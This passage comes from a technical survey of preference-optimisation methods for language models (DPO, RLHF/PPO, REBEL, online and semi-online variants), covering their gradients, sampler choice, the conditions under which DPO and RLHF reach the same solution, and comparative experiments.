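While A is rare, the derivative is about $K-1$ times that of the policy gradient, but each training target requires $K$ samples. The derivative is still proportional to A's probability until $K$ is large enough for the samples to include A fairly often.

Filtering by a threshold, as in ReST, gives a small or a large gradient depending on which samples it is averaged over. Averaged over all samples, the gradient of the responses that pass is exactly the gradient of the probability of passing, which is a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. For A it is about 0.001. Averaged over only the responses that pass, it is 0.999, as in SFT, but finding one such response takes about 1,000 samples. If the passing responses from all prompts go into one dataset, a prompt solved once in 1,000 attempts contributes one example for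 every 1,000 from a prompt that the policy always solves. Keeping the same number of responses per prompt removes this imbalance but requires far more sampling on the hard prompts.

Exponential weights can make the expected gradient large. With a temperature of 0.1, A's weight is about 22,000 times that of B or C, and a weighted average over all possible responses would give a derivative of about 0.96 for A's logit. But a batch of eight samples usually contains no A, in which case all eight weights are equal. When a batch does contain A, nearly all the weight goes to it. Normalising the weights within each batch therefore gives almost the same result as keeping the best of eight, about 0.007. With exponential weighting, the problem becomes sampling noise, which larger batches can reduce.

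Quark's binning has a different weakness on hard prompts because it ranks each response against the whole pool, including responses to other prompts. If every response to a hard prompt scores badly, none gets the token for the best bin. The model then has to learn from other prompts what a good response looks like and apply that to the hard one.

In fixed-data versions such as Hu and colleagues', the responses can come from a source other than the current policy, and then their average gradient under the policy need not be zero. Selection still matters, because imitating every response would copy the bad ones as well as the good. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao et al. justify theoretically the weighting of data that doesn't come from the current policy, and they also recommend regularising the updates.

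### Regression on reward differences

REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues introduced in *REBEL* (2024), uses the size of the reward difference instead of only its sign. In round $t$, it samples two responses to each prompt and fits the change in their log-probabilities to the difference between their rewards:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y'}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right)^2\right]$$

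Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. The loss resembles IPO's, but each pair has its own target. If two responses score the same, their target difference is zero, which the policy already satisfies, so REBEL gives no gradient on the pair. This avoids the random steps that online DPO takes on ties.

When both responses come from $\pi_t$, the first gradient step of each round is the policy gradient multiplied by $4/\eta$, so REBEL starts slowly on the same prompts where the policy gradient is small. Solving the regression exactly would make much more progress than that first step suggests, because the solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\eta = 1$, the odds of A would grow by a factor of 2.7 in every round, and A would reach 50% after seven rounds.

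Solving the regression by gradient descent is still slow. Only 0.2% of the sampled pairs contain A, so errors on A hardly affect the loss. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent needs about 170 steps to cover nearly two thirds of the distance to the first round's solution, and about 17,000 steps if A's initial probability is 0.00001. REBEL separates how far the policy should move from how quickly an optimiser can move it, but when the pairs are sampled from the policy, that speed still depends on how often A appears.

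### Choosing which responses to compare

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same dependence for DPO with any source of pairs. In its formula, one step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to both how often the response appears in the pairs and the gap between its true and predicted win rates. The theorem also implies that a response absent from the data keeps its probability, but this leaves out the constraint that probabilities sum to one. When "A over B" was the only pair in the example, the probability of the absent response C rose from 40% to 89%.

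Sampling $K$ candidates and comparing the best with one further sample makes good responses appear more often. Kim and colleagues analyse this method in a linear model with Gaussian noise. When the policy is far from its target, best-of-$K$ sampling increases the curvature of the loss and raises an upper limit on the gradient, both of which can speed up training. Close to the target, the curvature is at least a quarter lower than with ordinary sampling, so the extra candidates help mainly early in training.

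For the three-response example, best-of-8 sampling raises the expected derivative for A's logit from 0.0001 to about 0.00045. The number of samples per pair grows by the same factor of 4.5, from two to nine, so the method reduces the number of training steps but not the amount of generation. It can still be worthwhile if responses are easy to score, because the model trains on fewer uninformative pairs.

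Kim and colleagues also tried this on a language model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best samples from the reference model, and the resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original pairs. They then trained a second round on new samples from the improved policy, which raised the win rate against the policy trained on the original pairs to 58.6%. The second-round policy had also received more training, so better samples may not account for the whole improvement.

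Mixing the policy with the reference model helps less with rare responses, because the mixture is unlikely to produce a good response that neither model would write. Calandriello and colleagues tested a version of online IPO that samples from such a mixture, and it performed about as well as ordinary online IPO. A person or a stronger model can supply the missing response, which can then be paired with a sample from the policy. In the example, if every pair contained A and one sample from the policy, the derivative for A's logit would again be about 0.05.

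*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies which response pairs would be ideal for training. It assumes a short list of responses with one adjustable logit each, rewards between 0 and 1, Bradley–Terry judges and exact gradients. If training samples both responses uniformly from the list, the error in every margin after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This bound doesn't depend on how likely the policy was to generate each response, since a rare response appears in as many pairs as a common one.

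Uniform sampling is not the fastest choice, because the logistic function flattens out for large reward differences. On those pairs, an error in the margin barely changes the predicted preference, so the gradient corrects it slowly. Sampling each pair in inverse proportion to the slope compensates for this. For a reward difference $d$, the inverse of the slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(d)} = 2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}$$

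The constant corresponds to uniform pairs, and the exponentials to pairs of one high-reward and one low-reward response. Mixing these two kinds of pair therefore corrects all the margins at nearly the same rate. The true rewards are unknown in practice, so Shi and colleagues use the implicit rewards instead. With this sampler, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. For five steps, that is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

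A language model cannot sample uniformly from all possible responses, since nearly all are meaningless strings. To apply the theory, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one over plausible responses. Under this replacement, both ordinary DPO and online DPO count as uniform sampling. The fast rates then apply only to responses the sampler can realistically produce, so a good answer outside that range is as hard to learn as before. Their practical sampler, which mixes the logits of different models, improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on the SafeRLHF dataset and 5.4% on another set of prompts.

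The choice of sampler can also change which policy DPO produces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies preferences that need not follow the Bradley–Terry model and proves that DPO has a unique best policy for each sampling distribution, though this policy generally has no explicit formula. Under that policy, each response's predicted win rate against responses drawn from the sampler equals its true win rate.

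Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. If the sampler draws all three equally often, every response wins half its comparisons and DPO leaves the policy the same as the reference model. If it draws B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons and C only 32.5%. DPO then gives A an implicit reward about 1.5 higher than C's. With a beta of 0.1, this makes A about three million times more likely relative to C than it was under the reference model, even though judges prefer C to A.

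## When direct preference optimisation reaches the same solution as reinforcement learning

DPO's gradient can be large where the policy gradient is tiny, but this helps only if training leads to the policy the developer wanted. Because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, people often call the two methods equivalent. This claim is about the final policy rather than the speed of training. It assumes that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class (the set of distributions the network can represent) contains the best policy, that the data cover the relevant responses, and that training minimises the loss completely.

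Real training violates all four conditions to some degree. Some violations make DPO and RLHF reach different solutions, while others lead both methods to the same solution, but not the one the developer intended.

### Judges who disagree

Judges can each be consistent and still violate the Bradley–Terry model as a group. Suppose a third of them rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward function predicts these majorities. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the Bradley–Terry model unreasonable for choices pooled across raters, and large datasets can hardly avoid such pooling.

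This problem affects both methods equally. Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss on the same pairs, except that DPO's rewards are implicit. If both can represent any reward function, they learn the same reward differences and therefore produce the same policy, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the example, with equal numbers of each pair, both give the three responses equal rewards and leave the reference model unchanged. Disagreement among judges is therefore a problem with the objective that both methods share, and is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

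### A response missing from the data

Suppose the dataset contains only the pair "A over B", and a third response, C, is as bad as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.012, 0.0002 and 0.9878, because A is 60 times as likely as B under both. But the second policy almost always answers C. Whether training moves towards the first or the second policy depends on the starting point and the network. Starting from the probabilities in the earlier example (0.001, 0.599 and 0.4), gradient descent with one logit per response reaches the same loss when the probabilities are about 0.32, 0.005 and 0.67.

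Training a reward model on this pair gives it no direct information about C either. But RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so the penalty grows as C becomes common. Suppose the reference model gives A and B about half the probability each and C one in a million. The policy that almost always answers C has a KL divergence of 13.6 from the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 1.36, which is more than the policy could gain if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even if the reward model wrongly gave C a reward of 1 and the other two 0, the exact RLHF solution would raise C's probability only to about 2.2%.

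Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem. They measure coverage by a number $C$ for which

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

DPO needs this condition to hold for every policy in the class, while RLHF needs it only for policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, if the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. If the learned rewards have an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, each method falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The value of $C$ depends on the method, and RLHF's is never larger than DPO's.

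They also give a counterexample for DPO when coverage fails. Suppose the reference model never generates a certain third response. With a beta of 0.1, lowering the implicit rewards of the other two responses by 0.01 from their values under the best policy reduces their probabilities by 9.5%, and the third response gains the probability they lose. The margin between the first two stays the same, so the loss does too, but the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite.

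A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so in a real model the divergence would be finite. DPO's guarantee is still of little practical use, since a single response with a reference probability of $10^{-60}$ can raise $C$ to $10^{60}$. This doesn't prove that DPO fails, because Song and colleagues' counterexample shows only that a bad policy with a low loss exists. They also point out that RLHF's value of $C$ can be exponentially large. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that it is unclear whether DPO can produce such a policy.

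Song and colleagues address the weakness with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from unlabelled samples drawn from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO's published win rate was still higher, so poor control of the KL divergence probably accounts for only part of the gap.

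A response can also be missing from the preference data without harm if the network generalises well. In another of their examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and each response starts with a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer the second response over the third raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, so the second response's logit doesn't change. Once the first response's logit has risen by 2 and the third's has fallen by 2, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the first response is the best, DPO has made it the most likely even though it never appeared in the data. Likelihood displacement helps in this case, but the same mechanism made "Yes" more likely when a model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The outcome depends on whether the network's features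 correspond to response quality.

### A policy class that is too small

A language model with a few billion parameters cannot represent every distribution over $10^{940}$ responses. Gopalan and colleagues prove that when no policy in the class has implicit rewards that match the true rewards, DPO finds the policy with the closest fit, and which fit is closest depends on how many times each pair appears in the data.

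They illustrate this with three responses, which can be given rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the best response more likely than the worst only by making the middle one less likely than the worst. The table gives the exact solutions when beta is 1, the starting probabilities are equal and Bradley–Terry judges provide unlimited data.

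| Solution | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only "middle against worst" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, only "best against middle" | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, only "best against worst" | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
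| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

If nearly all the pairs compare the middle response with the worst, DPO learns that the middle one is better, but the policy has only one parameter, so this also lowers the probability of the best response. The policy ends up worse than the reference model, even though the labels are correct and the gradient did not vanish before training reached the minimum. RLHF avoids this because its reward model can score the three responses separately, and the policy step uses all three scores.

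Gopalan and colleagues conclude from this example that good coverage isn't enough for DPO, since it fails even though the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. This is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit rewards are nearly correct. The failure also requires a lopsided dataset. If people sampled pairs from this reference model, all three comparisons would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy, though less than RLHF does.

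Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward. In the example, the best and middle responses could both receive a $\delta$ of 1.5. That accounts for their lead over the worst response, so the policy only has to account for the difference between the best and the middle. A penalty pushes the average of $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ towards zero to keep $\delta$ from absorbing what the policy should learn.

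Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO and to 27.1% with DPO. The theory may not explain AuxDPO's larger gain. The dataset has far fewer responses than the model has parameters, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. The benefit may therefore come from enforcing the constraint loosely.

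### When DPO has the better model

A reward model can also be too limited, in which case DPO may have the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works through the combinations of these limits, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
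|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Online DPO cannot always close the gap in the second case. In the fourth case, when both methods can express the same rewards, online DPO can outperform RLHF and ordinary DPO, because sampling from the current policy concentrates the fit on responses that the policy generates.

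The third case is plausible, since InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. Shi and colleagues still expect the second case to be more common, because the best policy is often more complicated than the reward it maximises.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, defend DPO on similar grounds. They study rewards that are linear in a set of features and policies whose logits are linear. If no linear reward matches the true one, RLHF has an error that more data cannot remove. DPO's corresponding error is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the best policy overall. They propose reducing this error by lowering $\beta$, which works only if the divergence grows more slowly than $1/\beta$ as $\beta$ falls. That may not hold when the policy class cannot approximate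 the best policy as it concentrates on a single response. DPO also needs more data at lower $\beta$, since its sampling error is proportional to $1/(\beta n)$ for $n$ pairs.

### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. In their account, the methods are equivalent only if every pair in the data satisfies

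$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

An earlier example violates this condition. The reference model made the dispreferred response $e^{50}$ times as likely as the preferred one, the reward difference was 4 and beta was 0.1. The left side is therefore −50 and the right side is −40. The best policy under RLHF still makes the dispreferred response $e^{10}$ times as likely as the preferred one.

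But the exact DPO solution does the same. DPO's derivation uses only reward differences and holds whichever response the best policy favours. The inequality is better understood as a test of whether the shared objective ranks a pair correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the dispreferred response in such cases, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

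Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), changes the objective by adding a bonus for ranking the training pairs correctly. After an approximation, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(m_\theta - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus. Taken literally, this is unworkable for long responses. With reference probabilities of $10^{-60}$, the subtracted term is $2 \times 10^{60}$ times $\gamma$, so almost any setting would hold the weight factor at 1 throughout training. An implementation would have to rescale the probabilities.

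A second version avoids the reciprocals by requiring a minimum log ratio between the two responses. If that minimum is 1 in the example, the weight factor starts at 0.994 and falls to 0.5 only when the preferred response is $e$ times as likely as the other. Like SimPO, this version makes the weight depend on the policy's current ranking, but it moves the policy much further from the reference model than ordinary RLHF would.

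On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons when trained with CPO, 30.0% with SimPO and 28.9% with DPO. The 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap.

### What a separate reward model can add

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy when trained on the same preference pairs, if their reward functions come from the same class and the policy class contains the solution. A reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. It is therefore puzzling that RLHF sometimes beats DPO when both use the same pairs.

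They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same preferences, and both the offline and online runs used DPO as the optimiser. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Online training did clearly better than offline training with the same number of gradient steps. It even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

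Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so the advantage did not come from extra samples alone. Weaker regularisation cannot fully explain it either, because both kinds of run used the same regulariser.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a reward model can be more accurate than a policy trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which depends on a reference summary that is not given to the reward model.

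These tests support the explanation but don't settle it, because each changed the source of the labels as well as the difficulty of judging, and all the experiments used small models for summarisation.

Swamy and colleagues also found that an ordinary reward model was more accurate on held-out preference pairs than one built from the policy's log-probabilities, and that adding DPO's reference model to the latter lowered accuracy further. The three models ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

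A simplified case suggests one reason. Suppose training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the last layer. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden vector that represents the whole response. If the network represents "Yeah" much like "Yes" and "Nope" much like "No", the model will also score "Yeah" above "Nope". In DPO, with the same restriction, only the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No" change. The log-probabilities of "Yeah" and "Nope" then shift by the same amount, so the implicit reward margin between them stays at zero. When the other layers also learn, DPO can generalise to new words, but it still depends more directly than an explicit reward model on which tokens appeared in the training pairs.

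A policy also has to learn how each token affects what comes next. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is good. The reference model chooses a good second token 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. Although the reward depends only on the second token, with a beta of 1 the best policy roughly doubles the reference model's odds of choosing the first opening over the other.

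Shi and colleagues use a two-token task to show how much this can increase error. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the best policy's choice of first token may depend on all $d$. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model that favours sparse solutions has an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, up to smaller factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, these expressions are about 0.1 and 1.

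The comparison favours DPO after about a million preference pairs, because its expression falls faster as data accumulate and becomes smaller than the reward model's. A slower estimator would keep the reward model ahead. The reward model's advantage also relies on an explicit preference for sparse solutions, which the standard reward-model loss lacks. In experiments with GPT-2-large, ordinary reward learning still did better than DPO's implicit rewards when preference data were scarce.

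### Training that stops short of the minimum

The last premise is that training minimises the loss completely, which is often impossible for DPO. When every pair has a single label, a sufficiently flexible policy can always lower the loss by widening its margins, as in IPO's argument about unanimous preferences. The resulting policy therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the network, as well as the objective.

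RLHF doesn't satisfy this premise either. Most of the results in its favour assume that the policy step finds the exact optimum for the learned reward. In the three-response example where the good response started with a probability of 0.00001, the policy gradient needed about 66,000 steps to raise that probability to one half, compared with about 220 for DPO on suitable pairs. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps would get a much better policy from DPO, regardless of which method has the better optimum.

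Nika and colleagues prove that both methods converge exponentially fast in their linear setting. But their result for DPO applies to ordinary gradient descent, while for RLHF they analyse a version of natural policy gradient, which is infeasible for language models.

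## How the methods compare in experiments and in current training pipelines

PPO and DPO differ in their losses, the source of their training responses and their reward signals. A benchmark gap between them could come from any of these differences, or from how carefully people tuned each method. An experiment can show which factor matters only if it holds most of the others fixed.

### PPO and DPO in 2024

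In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when developers had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. They found that this was largely because PPO is easy to set up badly. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases that check each solution. The table shows how often the model solved an introductory problem within five attempts.

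| Training | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

Iterative DPO samples new responses from the model and builds preference pairs from them, here based on how the responses did on test cases. PPO's lead over iterative DPO depended on its settings. It scored 16 points lower than iterative DPO with its first settings and 10 points higher with its final ones. PPO's lead also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, it did no better than SFT (29.4% against 30.0%), although iterative DPO did much worse, at 20.9%.

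On CodeContest, which has harder problems, ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one epoch it wrote meaningless code and solved none of the test problems, while SFT solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. The zero score suggests that DPO training failed, which a different learning rate or beta might have prevented, so it is weak evidence about how DPO performs when training succeeds.

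In the code experiments, the feedback for both PPO and iterative DPO came from tests, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the results. The two methods still differed in their losses and in how recently the policy had generated the responses.

Experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, show how much DPO depends on its data. A Llama-2-7B model finetuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. An extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training with DPO on pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, made models less likely to refuse.

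Without that filtering, 99.9% of iterative DPO's answers were safe, about the same as PPO's, but PPO's answers were considerably more helpful. When both started from the model already trained with SFT on safe responses, PPO scored 4.47 for helpfulness and iterative DPO about −3. The most helpful version of DPO scored 2.46, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. DPO used the preference pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives average scores across 11 benchmarks.

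| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

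Both methods used the same human or synthetic preference labels, so PPO's advantage did not come from extra preference information. It could have come from the loss, the fresh responses generated during training or the separate reward model. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, which may account for some of their gains.

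In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward model by replacing the 13-billion-parameter model with one of 70 billion while keeping PPO and its prompts fixed. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger model improved the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But in PPO training, switching to the larger model raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

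A separate reward model also lets PPO train on prompts nobody has labelled. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the best PPO model reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% after SFT. DPO cannot use such prompts unless someone first generates and labels responses to them.

### Fresh and fixed responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled a fixed set of response pairs. The offline runs trained a policy directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh samples from the policy. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

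At the same KL divergence from the reference model, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The offline runs had the advantage of using many combinations of settings, while the online runs used only one. The online runs also learned from imperfect labels, so a better reward signal is unlikely to explain their higher scores.

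Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by training a policy offline on all the labelled pairs from an online run, in random order. This barely helped on three tasks, but it nearly closed the gap on the fourth, which used conversations from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

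Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline responses were too poor. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers, offline training improved only slightly on SFT. They found that offline training worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training starts. A big difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

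This result complicates the three-response example, in which DPO learned fastest from a pair containing a response that the policy almost never gave. IPO also gives every pair the same initial weight, however unlikely its responses are, so a vanishing weight cannot explain why the policy learned so little from the better responses. In a real network, a large gradient on text that the policy rarely generates may do little to improve the text it does generate.

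A third explanation was that the preference model ranks pairs of responses more accurately than a policy does. It was more accurate, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' later results, but the offline policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not produce better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than online training did, so a policy could become better at ranking a pair while becoming less likely to produce either response.

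Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair to test whether the gap came from lowering the probability of the worse responses. Online training still did better than offline training on most tasks. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so coverage explained more of the gap than it had under IPO. Increasing the policy to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly, and on two of three tasks the shuffled pairs came closer to online training as the model grew. Their evidence against coverage as the explanation is therefore strongest for small models and pairwise losses.

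In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues used a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often they updated the model that generates responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO used the current policy at every step, and semi-online DPO copied the current policy into the generator every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also ran GRPO on the same prompts with the same source of rewards, which for mathematics was a program that checked the answers.

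| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The DPO rows differ mainly in how recent the responses are, and responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones. Semi-online training is also easier to organise, because the generator can write responses to many prompts in parallel while training continues. However, on general instructions with a reward model as the judge, updating the generator only every 100 steps made training too unstable.

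On those instructions, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, while online DPO won 83.1%. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, and responses generally grew longer during training. AlpacaEval's length correction and the way the team selected checkpoints should remove some of the effect of length on the win rates, but perhaps not all of it.

### The effect of the loss

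The last two rows of the table nearly isolate the effect of the loss, because Online DPO and GRPO used the same starting model, prompts and checker. Their scores differ by less than a point on all three mathematics tests. On general instructions, Online DPO led GRPO by 83.1% to 75.2% on AlpacaEval, but GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

One remaining difference is that GRPO learns from every response in a group, while DPO uses one pair. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore averaged the DPO loss over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, but this did not substantially change the results. One would roughly expect this from the derivation in which the first steps of online DPO and GRPO are the same apart from a constant.

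Adding an SFT term to online DPO did not help either. They say this is because the preferred responses did not become much less likely in their runs, so there was little likelihood displacement to correct. Online DPO had other problems, including sudden divergence, which was less common with a larger epsilon (the small constant in the denominator of each Adam update). They suggest that with a very small epsilon, Adam takes steps of almost constant size even when the gradient is close to zero, so the steps mostly follow noise.

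In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared only offline losses. They ran eight methods on the same SFT model and preference pairs, and tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. This isolates the effect of the loss better than the other studies do, but the comparison doesn't cover policy gradients. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike pairwise losses, pointwise losses raise or lower each response's score separately.

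| Method | Type of loss | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 2.6% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% |

The margin of error for the eight preference-trained methods is between 1.5 and 2 points, so the four pairwise losses are practically tied. The gap between the two types is more convincing. Of the 70 possible groups of four methods, the pairwise group had the largest lead over the remaining four on every measure for this model. Mistral 7B gave the same pattern. The types were hard to separate with a 3-billion-parameter model, and on an easy summarisation task every method won between 87% and 93% of comparisons.

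Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which does not change their order. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to do this and still order the scores well, while on a very hard task it has too little for either type of loss to do well. Toy experiments supported this explanation, but it is less certain that this is the main cause in large models.

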